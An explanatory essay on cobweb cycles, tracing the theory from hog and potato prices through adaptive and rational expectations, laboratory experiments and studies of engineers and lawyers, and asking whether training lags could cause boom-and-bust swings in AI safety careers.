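# Labor-market cobweb cycles and AI safety careers

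## How a training delay can turn a shortage into a glut

A cobweb cycle is a repeating swing between shortage and surplus in a market where supply takes a long time to adjust. Producers, or people choosing an occupation, decide based on current conditions, but their decisions affect supply only after a delay. By then, many others have made the same choice. Economists developed the idea around 1930 to explain farm prices and later applied it to occupations that require years of study.

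Suppose a student starts a PhD in a year when employers in the field cannot fill their vacancies. Pay is high, recruiters complain in public, and advisers urge everyone with the right background to apply. The student's choice is reasonable given those signs, but several hundred others have made the same choice for the same reasons. They can barely see one another, because counts of job applicants don't include people in the second year of a doctorate. Five years later they all finish at about the same time, and there are too few good jobs for them. Undergraduates who see this choose other fields, which leaves this one short of people again five years after that.

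Does this pattern describe people who take PhDs or retrain to work on AI safety? If it does, even in part, would better or faster career advice make the swings smaller or larger?

AI safety work is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as studying what happens inside a model, testing models for dangerous abilities, or drafting rules for developers. The training lag for this work, the time between deciding to enter the field and being ready for a job in it, can be anywhere from almost nothing to more than five years. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research jobs right away, and points people who hope to lead research towards a PhD in machine learning, which commonly takes about five years. Fellowships, which are mentored placements of a few months,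 fall in between. Pivotal Research, for instance, runs one in London where about 25 fellows spend nine weeks on a project with a mentor, and it offers strong projects up to six more months.

### Pigs, potatoes and a name

An older name for the pattern is the hog cycle, but Pierre de Boisguilbert noted something like it in French grain prices in 1704, according to Poitras (2023) in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. In *Acting as a farmer with spider web and pig cycle*, Poppe (2023) traces the first description of the German *Schweinezyklus* to Gerlich, who found in 1911 that prices peaked about every four years.

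People trying to forecast pork prices found the explanation in the 1920s. Schmitt (1962), in *Der Schweinezyklus und die „Dynamik“ in den Wirtschaftswissenschaften*, mainly credits Mordecai Ezekiel in the United States (1926) and Arthur Hanau in Germany (1927). Both saw that the price of pigs relative to feed determines how many sows farmers breed, and so how many pigs reach the market much later, when the price may be quite different.

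*Factors Affecting the Price of Hogs* (Haas and Ezekiel, 1926) compared the records of three Indiana farms over seven years. One farmer kept about the same number of sows whatever the price. The second varied the herd based on expected prices and, in five of the seven years, had more hogs to sell when prices were high or fewer when they were low. The third varied the herd based on current and past prices and, in five of the seven years, had few hogs when prices were high and many when they were low. Haas and Ezekiel judged that most hog farmers behaved like the third.

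Haas and Ezekiel also described how the mistake builds up. In the spring of 1906 hog prices became favorable relative to corn for the first time in several years, and farmers bred more sows. The extra pigs had not yet reached the market that fall, so prices stayed good and farmers increased breeding again, both then and in early 1907. In late 1907 and 1908 the pigs from all these increases reached the market together, and prices fell. Farmers then cut back for too long, because prices stayed low until the earlier cuts reduced the supply. The bulletin's summary says that producers tend to "overshoot the mark". Applied to careers, overshoot means that a field has more trained entrants than it can employ because too many people responded to an earlier shortage. An excess of applicants with some other cause is not overshoot in this sense.

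The theory grew out of a statistical problem. The American economist Henry Ludwell Moore wanted to estimate both a supply curve and a demand curve for potatoes, but he had only one price and one harvest for each year. Each such pair is a point where supply and demand meet, so the data cannot trace out two separate curves. *The statistical origin of the cobweb diagram* (Lendjel, 2000) shows how Moore got around this in 1925. He matched each year's harvest with that year's price to get the demand curve, and with the previous year's price to get the supply curve. This statistical trick also implied that farmers plant according to last year's price.

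Moore assumed that his potato market would return to balance after a disturbance. In 1930 three economists, Umberto Ricci, Henry Schultz and Jan Tinbergen, worked out what such a pair of curves implies, apparently without knowing of one another's work. Schultz gave only an example in which the swings die out, but Ricci and Tinbergen showed that a market like this might never settle. Nicholas Kaldor named the result the "cobweb theorem" in 1934 because of how the diagram looks. In *The Cobweb Theorem*, Ezekiel (1938) brought this work together, extended the analysis to longer delays, and argued that not every commodity cycle is a cobweb. Economists of the time found the result disturbing because it did not depend on monopoly or government interference. According to Poitras, Ezekiel concluded that even pure competition with unchanging supply and demand curves could leave resources idle.

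### The labor version

An appendix to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the same cycle with engineers instead of pigs. The market begins in balance. Then demand jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. A few engineers may put off retirement or come back early from parental leave, but new ones need about four years of study. Until they graduate, the market adjusts mainly through higher pay, and employers complain of a shortage. The higher pay draws in as many students as would want to be engineers if that pay lasted. But when they graduate, employers will hire that many people only at a lower wage, and the complaints of shortage give way to talk of a glut. Enrolment falls, some engineers leave the workforce, and after four more years there are too few again. On a chart of pay against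 employment, a line through these points turns at right angles around the balance point, like a thread in a cobweb.

Two equations describe this process. Each period lasts one training lag, w(t) is pay in period t, and L(t) is the number of new entrants who arrive in that period.

w(t) = a − b·L(t)

L(t) = c + d·w(t−1)

The first is the demand side, where each extra entrant lowers pay by b. The second is the supply side, where each extra unit of pay brings in d more people. These people respond to pay in the previous period, when they decided to enter. Pay here stands for the demand signal, which is whatever entrants use to judge whether a field needs people. Vacancies, grants or published advice could also be the signal.

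There is one level of entry, L\*, at which nothing changes from period to period. Putting the first equation into the second and solving gives L\* = (c + ad)/(1 + bd), with a matching level of pay, w\*. What happens away from that point follows in two steps. If the last cohort was too large, pay was too low in proportion:

w(t−1) − w\* = −b·[L(t−1) − L\*]

And if pay was too low, the next cohort is too small in proportion:

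L(t) − L\* = d·[w(t−1) − w\*]

Substituting the one into the other gives

L(t) − L\* = −bd·[L(t−1) − L\*]

So each deviation from balance is −bd times the one before, and gluts and shortages alternate because of the minus sign. The response ratio, r = bd, is the size of each swing relative to the previous one when entrants rely on current conditions. After n periods, the deviation is (−r)ⁿ times the original.

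Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra entrant lowers yearly pay by $100 and each extra $1,000 of pay attracts eight more people. Then r = 100 × 0.008 = 0.8. If one cohort has 50 entrants too many, pay drops $5,000 below its balance level and deters 40 people, so the next cohort is 40 short. Pay then rises to $4,000 above balance and attracts 32 too many, and the swings keep shrinking. If each $1,000 attracts twelve people instead of eight, r is 1.2 and the swings grow, so the same surplus of 50 leads to a shortfall of 60, then a surplus of 72.

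| Response ratio | Start | After 1 lag | After 2 lags | After 3 lags | After 4 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 (shrinking swings) | +50 | −40 | +32 | −26 | +20 |
| r = 1 (steady swings) | +50 | −50 | +50 | −50 | +50 |
| r = 1.2 (growing swings) | +50 | −60 | +72 | −86 | +104 |

Ricci drew these three cases in 1930, and textbooks have repeated them since. When the response ratio r is below 1, the swings shrink until the market settles. At exactly 1 they stay the same size forever, and above 1 they grow. Moore's potato data fell in the last group. In the figures Lendjel reproduces, price falls by 1.425 for each unit of harvest along the demand curve and rises by 1.222 along the supply curve, so r is 1.425/1.222, or about 1.17. Ricci wrote that on these numbers an equilibrium, once broken, was lost forever. But he also showed that a slight change in the supply curve was enough to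 make the swings steady or shrinking, so an estimate of r near 1 can't reliably show which case applies.

Growing swings cannot go on for long. With 200 entrants at balance, the r = 1.2 sequence would require fewer than zero entrants by the ninth period. *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem* (Larson, 1967) reviews Norman Buchanan's argument that in the steady and growing cases, producers as a group lose more in the bad periods than they gain in the good ones, and that these losses must eventually change how they respond. Gustav Akerman added that producers who have expanded do not return fully to their old supply curve when prices fall, which also damps the swing. Occupations probably behave similarly. A field that has disappointed two cohorts in a row is likely to attract fewer people at any given level of pay.

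The length of the training lag does not affect r. In this model, longer training makes the swings slower, while their size depends on how strongly pay reacts to a few extra people, multiplied by how strongly people react to pay. In a small field with few employers, pay could react strongly to extra people even if entrants are not especially motivated by money.

### How long a cycle lasts

A cohort that is too large leads to one that is too small, which leads to another that is too large. A full cycle therefore lasts two training lags, or eight years for a four-year engineering degree and ten for a five-year PhD.

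That prediction fits poorly with the hog market, which inspired the model. A hog takes about 12 months to produce, so the cycle should last two years, but Larson pointed out that it usually lasts about four. *Understanding Hog Production and Price Cycles* reports that U.S. cycles averaged four years between 1950 and 1987 and ranged from three to seven.

Larson's own explanation, first set out in *The Hog Cycle as Harmonic Motion* (1964), assumes that farmers keep enlarging their herds while the price is good and keep shrinking them while it is bad, rather than choosing a herd size to fit today's price. Planned output therefore keeps rising until the price falls back to normal, a quarter of a cycle after the price peaks. The supply of pork peaks when the price is lowest, half a cycle after the price peak. The production lag must account for the quarter cycle in between, so a full cycle lasts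 four times the lag. Haas and Ezekiel's account of 1906 and 1907, in which farmers added sows season after season, looks more like this than like the two equations.

The difference matters for careers because training programmes admit people every year, not once per training lag. If departments and funders add places each year while the field seems short of people, five yearly intakes will have started before the first one graduates. By Larson's rule, the cycle in a field that relies on five-year PhDs would last about twenty years instead of ten.

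### What the model takes for granted

Those two lines of algebra rest on assumptions that hold better for pigs than for people, and not perfectly even for pigs.

In the cobweb model, everyone who starts training finishes it and takes the same amount of time. But Ezekiel conceded that farmers can plow under a crop they have planted, and students can likewise leave a PhD early or shift it to a neighboring topic.

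The swings in the model come mostly from entrants' naive expectations, meaning they assume that conditions at the end of training will be the same as today's. If entrants count the people already in training when forecasting, the swings can shrink or disappear.

In the cobweb model, pay adjusts until every entrant has a job, so a glut lowers wages but doesn't cause unemployment. Where employers hold salaries steady, a glut would instead mean many applicants for each post, and the cycle would continue only if later entrants responded to the number of applicants.

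The model so far assumes that nobody can enter quickly from another field. Suppose instead that e more people enter at once for each extra dollar of this period's pay, so that L(t) = c + d·w(t−1) + e·w(t). The response ratio then becomes bd/(1 + be) instead of bd. In the growing case above, where r = 1.2, adding four quick entrants for every extra $1,000 of pay lowers the ratio to 1.2/1.4, about 0.86, so the swings die out instead of growing. The National Academy of Engineering makes this point about skilled foreign workers, who can arrive on temporary visas with no more than a year's lag, and concludes that immigration makes cycles faster and wage changes smaller. It attributes this in an appendix to a flatter supply curve, meaning that a given rise in pay brings in more people. But the speed of entry must also matter, because if the extra people still came a full lag late, a flatter curve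 would mean a larger d and therefore larger swings.

The equations also treat each cohort as if it were the whole workforce. That works for pigs, which leave the market when the farmer sells them, so each period's supply is that period's pigs. But a researcher may stay for thirty years, so each new cohort joins everyone who trained earlier. A single cohort therefore moves pay less than the equations suggest, which lowers r. A surplus also takes longer to clear, because deterring newcomers does not remove the people already there. These differences matter less when the field is growing fast. If it doubles every few years, new entrants are a large part of the workforce and the equations are not far off.

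### Shocks and steady oversupply

Many graduates enter a bad market without any cobweb, as is now happening in American computer science. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year, as AI cut into entry-level office work. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei noted that such adjustments have usually taken a few years, partly because students need time to see how graduating peers fare and partly because they find it hard to change majors. The class of 2026 chose its major before much of this was visible.

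In the equations, a fell, meaning that employers now offer less for any given number of graduates. This is an outside shock, so the resulting surplus of graduates did not come from an overreaction to an earlier shortage. But Revelio Labs, in *Computer science has hit its high water mark*, attributes the long boom before it to high and rising pay, so some overshoot might have happened anyway. The Next Web, in *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*, lists other possible causes of the decline in enrolment, including weaker preparation in mathematics and the rise of data science as a rival major, and concludes that the data cannot separate them.

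In the model, a cobweb always needs a shock to start it, because a market in balance stays in balance. One crowded cohort could therefore be the start of a cobweb or part of a single adjustment to a shock, and it takes at least one more training lag to tell which. It is a cobweb if so many students now avoid computer science that employers run short around 2030, bid up pay and draw in another crowd, whereas in a single adjustment enrolment settles at a lower level that matches lower demand.

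*Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, a mathematical treatment of the model, points out that a stable market can still fluctuate. If a market with r = 0.8 suffers a new shock every few years, it will keep swinging indefinitely, even though the effect of each shock would fade on its own. An irregular series of booms and slumps therefore doesn't prove that r is above 1, or even close to it.

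Oversupply can also be steady. Some occupations attract more people than they can employ year after year, because the work is interesting, admired or morally important, and people will accept poor odds to do it. In the equations, these occupations have a high c, the part of entry that does not depend on pay. A higher c raises the number of entrants at balance and lowers pay, and both then stay at those levels. If pay cannot fall far enough, some qualified people will always be without posts. To them, this feels like the glut in a cobweb cycle, but waiting for the next shortage would be a mistake, because nothing in this arrangement produces one.

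## How entrants forecast the job market they will meet

The basic equations contain a forecast, although it is easy to miss. Someone deciding whether to start a PhD cares about pay at the end of it, so today's pay matters only as a guide to what pay will be then. To see how much depends on this guess, replace w(t−1) in the supply equation with wᵉ(t), the pay that entrants expect to find in period t:

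L(t) = c + d·wᵉ(t)

The demand equation stays as it was. Combining the two and measuring from the balance level gives

w(t) − w\* = −r·[wᵉ(t) − w\*]

If r is 1.2 and entrants expect pay to be $1,000 above balance, too many people enter and pay turns out to be $1,200 below balance. If they expect pay to be below balance, too few enter and pay turns out to be above it. Whether a cycle follows depends on how the next cohort forecasts pay after seeing this result.

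With naive expectations, each cohort takes the latest pay as its forecast, so wᵉ(t) = w(t−1), which produces the original cobweb. Muth pointed out in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that the forecast and the outcome then fall on opposite sides of equilibrium, so people who expect good pay get bad pay, and the few who enter despite expecting bad pay do well. Henry Schultz, who helped work out the model in 1930, accepted that it implied farmers do not learn from experience, but he thought such behavior was "not to be ruled out as extremely improbable".

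### Averaging over earlier conditions

The American economist Marc Nerlove assumed that producers are less hasty than this. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, gave them adaptive expectations, which means that they move their forecast only part of the way towards the latest observed conditions:

wᵉ(t) = wᵉ(t−1) + λ·[w(t−1) − wᵉ(t−1)]

The weight on the newest observation, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 gives the naive rule. At λ = 0.5, half of the forecast comes from the latest pay, a quarter from pay one training lag earlier, an eighth from pay two lags earlier, and so on.

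Write x(t) for wᵉ(t) − w\*, the amount by which the forecast exceeds balance pay. Last period's pay was −r·x(t−1) away from balance, so

x(t) = (1 − λ)·x(t−1) + λ·[−r·x(t−1)]

x(t) = [1 − λ(1 + r)]·x(t−1)

Pay and entry both move in proportion to the forecast, so their deviations change by the same factor, 1 − λ(1 + r), each period. Suppose r = 1.2, where naive entrants produce growing swings, and one cohort has 50 people too many because its members' forecast was too high.

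| Weight on newest observation | Factor | Start | After 1 lag | After 2 lags | After 3 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (naive) | −1.2 | +50 | −60 | +72 | −86 |
| λ = 0.5 | −0.1 | +50 | −5 | under 1 | under 1 |
| λ = 0.3 | +0.34 | +50 | +17 | +6 | +2 |

With the invented figures used earlier ($100 less pay for each extra entrant, twelve more entrants for each extra $1,000), the crowded cohort lowers pay to $5,000 below balance. Naive newcomers expect pay to stay there, so 60 fewer enter than at balance. Newcomers with λ = 0.5 start from a forecast about $4,170 above balance and move it halfway to the new pay level. Their forecast is then only about $420 below balance, so just five fewer enter. At λ = 0.3 the forecast never drops below balance, and the surplus shrinks without turning into a shortage.

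The swings shrink as long as λ(1 + r) is less than 2. For r = 1.2, that means any λ below about 0.91, so keeping a tenth of the old forecast is enough. The three rows of the table have the same employers and pay scales and differ only in the weight entrants put on the latest news. A heavy weight can destabilise a market that slower averaging would calm. *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* shows that forecasts based on a longer run of past prices also steady the market in a more general model, so the result doesn't depend on Nerlove's formula.

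Averaging doesn't guarantee stability, though. Poitras recounts how Nerlove estimated supply and demand for three American crops between 1909 and 1932. Cotton and corn appeared stable, but wheat still appeared unstable. Nerlove found this hard to believe and suggested that the instability might hold only within a certain range of prices.

People who average are also slow to notice a permanent change in demand. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.1, each lag multiplies the error by 0.78, so 37% of it remains after four lags, or twenty years for a five-year PhD. *Memory, market stability and the nonlinear cobweb theorem* describes an averaging rule that gives the oldest prices the most weight. Under that rule the market always settles, but almost always at the wrong price, because forecasters pay too little attention to their recent errors.

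The market adjusts fastest when λ = 1/(1 + r), or about 0.45 for r = 1.2. The factor is then zero, and the market reaches its new balance after a single lag. Muth's formulas show that this weight also gives the best forecast when every shock is permanent. When some shocks are temporary, the best weight also depends on how large they are compared with the permanent ones. To choose λ well, an entrant would have to know r and the relative size of the two kinds of shock, and a young field has few earlier observations to average.

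### Counting the people already in training

Muth proposed replacing rules of thumb with the assumption that producers' forecasts match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the information available. He called such expectations rational, and they are the ideal case of forward-looking expectations.

In the equation for w(t), the only forecast that comes true is w\*. Any other forecast puts pay on the opposite side of w\* from the forecast. If entrants expect w\*, a surplus in one cohort doesn't affect the size of the next, and the cycle disappears however large r is. Unforeseeable events still move pay, but entrants don't respond in a way that causes a further swing.

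A prospective PhD student who forecasts this way estimates how many people are already in training, how many will start this year, and what employers will pay once all of them have finished. The student also considers any already visible reasons for demand to grow or shrink.

In Muth's theory, individuals' forecasts can be far off as long as their errors are not strongly correlated, because the optimists and the pessimists then roughly cancel out. Muth also did not claim that business people solve equations.

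His main argument was about incentives. If economic theory predicts prices better than producers do, anyone who understands the theory can profit by storing the product to sell later, running a firm, or selling forecasts to firms. As people take these opportunities, the gap between the producers' forecasts and the theory's should close. The naive farmer also has reason to change how he forecasts, because his errors are very predictable and lose him money.

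Edwin Mills raised a similar objection to Nerlove's rule in the same year. Poitras quotes his complaint that the rule makes otherwise rational people hold expectations that are "continuously contradicted by experience in a mechanical and easily perceived fashion". The objection applies even when the market is calm. In the λ = 0.3 row of the table, entrants overestimate pay three times in a row, by about $9,200, $3,100 and $1,100, and an observer who noticed the pattern could forecast better. Nerlove replied that adaptive expectations are rational in one special case, where a constant fraction of every past shock persists, but he conceded that they were unsatisfactory in general.

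Muth also had some evidence, all of it about farms and firms. Earl Heady and Donald Kaldor had found that farmers' average forecasts were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation. In other surveys, people tended to predict the direction of changes correctly but underestimate their size, whereas cobweb producers should get the direction wrong. Muth showed that good forecasters will also appear to underestimate changes, because their forecasts leave out shocks that nobody can foresee and so vary less than the outcomes do.

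He added that shocks alone can make cycles look regular. If each period's price is unrelated to the last, prices will still peak every three production periods on average. In a field where training takes five years, that would mean a boom about every fifteen years, even without a cobweb. Nearly half a century later, Pashigian (2008) wrote in *Cobweb Theorem* that economists had still not settled whether systematic forecasting errors or accumulated shocks better explain observed price cycles.

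### A choice that most people make once

Most people choose a long course of training about once, whereas farmers repeatedly decide how many sows to breed. Borghans (1993), in *Educational choice and labour market information*, discusses the economist Sherwin Rosen's comparison of investing in business with investing in education. A fairly small group of trained professionals makes business investments and gets continual market feedback on its judgment. Young people and their parents make educational decisions, usually before the student has much practical experience, and they seldom get to try again.

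Muth's argument is considerably weaker for career choices. A student who entered at the wrong time may understand the mistake five years later, but the next cohort consists of different people. Most other ways of profiting from the error also fail. A trader who expects bacon prices to rise can buy bacon now and store it, and Muth showed that such trading spreads a shock over several periods and makes prices steadier. There is no equivalent way to hold a surplus of new researchers until a shortage year.

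People can still sell forecasts, and governments give them away. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics has made occupational forecasts since 1962 and publishes them in a handbook for people choosing a career. But students who read the same handbook, or the same news stories about high salaries, are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out the way Muth's theory requires.

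None of this shows that students are naive. They lack practice at forecasting the job market, but they can ask a supervisor who has watched several cohorts look for work. Borghans criticises cobweb models for assuming that students go by current conditions without explaining why, and models with rational expectations for leaving no role for public forecasts. Studies of such forecasts tend to treat them as perfect or to assume that students trust them completely, though even experts find it hard to predict demand for an occupation.

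### When only some entrants look ahead

A real cohort probably contains both kinds of entrant. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) analyses a cobweb market in which some producers foresee the price and the others are naive. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) sets out the equations step by step.

Let f be the share of entrants who are forward-looking. They respond to the pay they will actually meet, w(t), while the rest respond to w(t−1):

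L(t) = c + d·[f·w(t) + (1 − f)·w(t−1)]

Write y(t) for L(t) − L\*, the number of entrants above balance. Pay is then b·y(t) below balance, and since r = bd,

y(t) = −r·f·y(t) − r·(1 − f)·y(t−1)

Moving the first term on the right over to the left and dividing gives

y(t) = −[r(1 − f)/(1 + r·f)]·y(t−1)

With r = 1.2 and f = 0.3, the factor is −0.84/1.36, or about −0.62. Each swing is more than a third smaller than the one before, whereas swings would grow by a fifth each time if everyone were naive.

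Suppose the last cohort was 50 people short, so pay is $5,000 above balance. Among the naive 70%, 42 too many people enter in response. The forward-looking 30% foresee that this will push pay below balance, and 11 of them who would normally have entered stay out, which reduces the surplus to 31. Forward-looking entrants therefore partly offset the people who follow the boom. In the equations, they have the same effect as the quick entrants from other fields in the previous section.

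Few of them are needed to stop the swings from growing. This requires r(1 − f) to be no larger than 1 + r·f, so f must be at least (r − 1)/(2r). That minimum is about 8% for r = 1.2 and 25% for r = 2, and it stays below half however large r becomes.

Those percentages assume perfect foresight, which Hommes notes requires knowing the equations, the size of each group, and what everyone else believes. Entrants need to know less if they ignore the current boom or slump and expect pay to return to its balance level. If a share f of entrants forecast this way, the factor is −r(1 − f). For r = 1.2, about 17% of entrants would have to do so to stop the swings from growing, twice as many as with perfect foresight.

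Brock and Hommes also let producers choose between the two kinds of forecast. Foresight takes at least some time and effort, while naive forecasts take none. Producers tend to pick whichever kind has recently been more profitable. The extra profit from foresight rises with the square of the naive forecast's error, so it is large when prices swing widely and close to zero when they are steady.

If foresight is free, half of the producers use it when the market is at rest, and the market is stable for any r. If foresight costs money, producers stop paying for it when the market is calm, because it seems to add nothing to the naive forecast. The naive share then grows, and the swings return until foresight is worth buying again. In an example from Hommes, r = 2.7, so by the formula above about 31% of producers must use foresight to keep the market stable. When producers switch readily to whichever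 forecast has recently been more profitable, the share using foresight falls below that level in quiet periods. Prices then alternate irregularly between calm and turbulence and never settle into a repeating cycle.

*Endogenous fluctuations in the demand for education* (2001) applies this idea to students. Each generation chooses its forecasting method after seeing how previous generations' methods fared. Because information about the returns to education is costly, students fall back on past conditions, which can destabilise enrolment. They adopt better methods, which dampen the cycle, only if earlier generations regretted their choices. This partly answers the point that nobody chooses a career twice, since students can learn from other people's mistakes. But in this model an earlier generation has to make those mistakes first, and once enrolment is steady, fewer students have regrets that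 later ones can learn from.

### Cobweb markets in the laboratory

Economists find it hard to observe what real producers expected, so they have built cobweb markets in which they can record every forecast. For *Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (2003), Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues recruited 108 people at the University of Amsterdam, mostly undergraduates, and divided them into 18 markets of six. Each participant acted as an adviser to producers of an unnamed good and predicted its price, between 0 and 10, in each of 50 periods. A computer calculated supply from the six predictions, added a small random shock and worked out the price. Participants then saw that price and a chart of all earlier prices.

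Participants earned more for more accurate predictions, averaging about 12 euros for 75 minutes. They did not know the supply and demand equations, how many others were in their market, or even that their own forecasts affected the price.

The 18 markets came in three types, with response ratios of 0.87, 1.96 and 7.75. Because the supply curve was S-shaped, naive forecasts in the two unstable types would have made prices alternate steadily between high and low rather than swing ever more widely. If everyone had been forward-looking, the price would have stayed at its balance level apart from random shocks, with a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 0.25. The ranges below cover the six markets of each type.

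| Response ratio | Forward-looking price | Average price, all 50 periods | Variance, all 50 periods | Variance, last 25 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 5.57 | 5.60–5.69 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.29–0.32 |
| 1.96 | 5.73 | 5.76–5.95 | 0.46–0.80 | 0.26–0.60 |
| 7.75 | 5.91 | 5.78–6.07 | 1.56–4.23 | 0.66–3.32 |

Although the participants had not seen the equations, average prices came very close to the forward-looking prediction in all 18 markets. The difference was statistically significant in only one market over all 50 periods, and in none over the last 25.

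How far prices strayed from that level depended on the ratio r. In the stable markets, the price variance over the last 25 periods did not differ significantly from the forward-looking benchmark. It was significantly higher in five of the six markets where r was 1.96 and in all six where r was 7.75. The variance averaged about 0.44 in the first of these groups and 1.8 in the second. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, was therefore about a third larger than the benchmark in the first group and more than two and a half times the benchmark in the second.

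Naive forecasting would have produced a hog cycle, with prices clearly alternating between high and low, but Hommes and colleagues found that pattern in only one of the most unstable markets, and weakly. Elsewhere, past prices barely helped predict the next one, so a clever participant could not easily have exploited the others' mistakes. By Muth's test of whether anyone could profit from a better forecast, participants were close to rational, even though their market was much more volatile than his theory predicts.

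The participants could still have earned more as a group. The experimenters simulated the most unstable market with everyone using adaptive expectations and a weight of only 0.2 on the latest price. Each forecaster would have earned about 38,000 points, compared with the 30,000 that participants averaged. In another simulation, everyone forecast the average of all past prices, and the market settled within about ten periods. Each new price counts for less in that average as the record lengthens, so λ keeps falling until even a very large response ratio doesn't destabilize the market.

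Other laboratory markets had broadly similar results. *Asymmetric commodity cycles* (Arango, 2008) reviews experiments going back to 1967, some with delayed supply and some in which the same producers chose output repeatedly. These experiments did not produce the regular cycles of cobweb theory, but some random fluctuation persisted.

All of these participants had much more practice than anyone choosing a career. The Amsterdam groups did noticeably better in their second 25 periods than in their first, but 25 five-year training lags would take 125 years, and no student would be present for more than a few of them. However, the experimenters hid from participants that other people's forecasts were moving the price, whereas someone considering a PhD in a popular field knows that others are considering it too, and can often find out how many started last year.

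## Tests of the model on engineers, lawyers and teachers

Outside a laboratory, nobody records what students expect, so economists have had to infer it from who enrols and when. They have studied American engineers most. First-year engineering enrolment in the United States rose from about 30,000 in 1950 to nearly 79,000 in 1957. It fell from almost 80,000 in 1965 to 52,000 in 1973, then more than doubled by 1982. Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, thought a cobweb cycle caused such swings. He analysed the years 1948 to 1972 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

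Engineering is a convenient profession to test. A bachelor's degree is enough to start work, whereas physicists and mathematicians usually need a graduate degree, and there are long records of enrolment, degrees and salaries. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out Freeman's equations, which in simpler notation are:

E(t) = a₁·S(t) − a₂·A(t) + a₃·E(t−1)

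S(t) = −c₀·G(t) + c₁·R(t) + c₂·D(t)

E is the number of first-year engineering students, S is engineers' starting salary, and A is pay in other professions. G is the number of engineers who graduated in the previous academic year, R is national spending on research and development, and D is the output of durable goods such as machinery. These are the supply and demand equations from earlier, except that each period is now a year instead of a whole training lag.

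The cobweb comes from G, because this year's graduates started their degrees four or five years ago. Freeman also assumed that employers add to the overshoot by basing next year's salaries on last year's supply of engineers. In a boom, they therefore raise pay too much and attract too many students.

In a later review, *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, Freeman (1982) summarised how strongly students respond to pay in a single profession. In the short run, a 10% rise in pay typically increases the number of entrants by less than 10%. If the higher pay lasts, the eventual increase is 30 to 40%, although the review's abstract implies 20 to 30%. Experienced specialists rarely go back to school to change fields, so the total workforce responds much less than the entering class.

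Freeman described the fluctuations in engineering as "stable and dampened", unlike the growing swings that had worried Ricci, and concluded that only a considerable shock could make enrolment greatly overshoot. He also modelled the markets for new lawyers, in *Legal Cobwebs* (1975), and for physicists, in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975). In the 1982 review, he judged that responses to pay explained a large part of the changes in enrolment and degrees across such professions.

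### Repeating the engineering study

Peter Syverson, then a master's student at Virginia Tech, tried to reproduce two versions of Freeman's model. The earlier version, published in 1971 and covering 1948 to 1967, fitted less well than Freeman had reported, and few of the coefficients were statistically significant. Syverson thought the patchy records of the first postwar years were a likely reason. His results for the 1976 version matched Freeman's almost exactly.

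Syverson then added the years up to 1986 and arrived at this equation, in which every variable is a logarithm:

E(t) = 17.16 − 0.26·G + 0.35·R + 0.26·D − 1.21·A + 0.90·E(t−1) − 0.43·E(t−2)

If 10% more engineers graduated last year, about 2.5% fewer students start engineering this year. A 10% rise in research spending increases the number who start by about 3%, and a 10% rise in pay outside engineering reduces it by about 11%. Population made no significant difference once the equation included these influences. Engineering enrolment fell in the early 1970s while the number of 18-year-olds was growing, and it peaked in the early 1980s after that number had begun to shrink.

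The table compares actual first-year enrolment with the model's estimates at each turning point and in the last two years. Syverson made these estimates with coefficients fitted to data from 1948 to 1984, so only the estimates for 1985 and 1986 test the model on new data.

| Year | Turning point | Actual | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Low | 30,100 | 37,863 |
| 1957 | High | 78,757 | 79,566 |
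| 1962 | Low | 64,707 | 65,664 |
| 1965 | High | 79,872 | 83,717 |
| 1973 | Low | 51,925 | 59,251 |
| 1982 | High | 115,303 | 106,976 |
| 1985 | – | 103,225 | 103,059 |
| 1986 | – | 99,238 | 96,067 |

The 1985 estimate is almost exact. The 1986 estimate is about 3,200 too low, which is only slightly better than assuming no change in enrolment from the year before (an error of about 4,000).

The equation also implies that enrolment would cycle after a disturbance even if research spending, durable goods and other pay stayed constant. If graduates are a fixed share of the first-year class four years earlier, each cycle lasts about nine years, and each swing is about 0.7 times the size of the one before. With a gap of five years, the cycle lasts nearly eleven years and the ratio is about 0.65. The response ratio r for American engineers would therefore be around 0.7, well below the level at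 which swings persist.

Syverson's main forecast shows the same pattern. With steady growth in the other variables, first-year enrolment rises from 92,712 in 1987 to 114,164 in 1992, then falls to 99,517 in 1997. The fall is 68% as large as the rise.

Syverson pointed out that a large class doesn't have to cause a glut. If demand keeps growing fast enough to absorb each larger class, salaries need not fall and the cycle need not enter a downturn.

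### Lawyers

Pashigian (1976) made the first serious challenge to the model in *The Market for Lawyers*. Like Muth, he doubted that people would keep making the same predictable mistake. Lawyers' training is also general enough that they can move into business when legal pay is poor, which limits how far a surplus can push pay down.

His model assumes that first-year law students correctly forecast average pay three years ahead, taking account of the lawyers already practising and the students already in law school. He estimated it on data for 1925 to 1940 and 1951 to 1970. Each year, the number of lawyers moved only 3 to 17% of the way towards the level at which a law degree would earn a normal return. At those rates, closing half the gap takes between four and 23 years.

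Pashigian found long periods of scarcity instead of alternating gluts and shortages. In 1929 lawyers earned about two-thirds more than was needed to compensate them for their training and the risk of failing. This premium had almost disappeared by the early 1950s but had risen to 29% by 1970. Demand for lawyers depended mainly on the growth of the whole economy.

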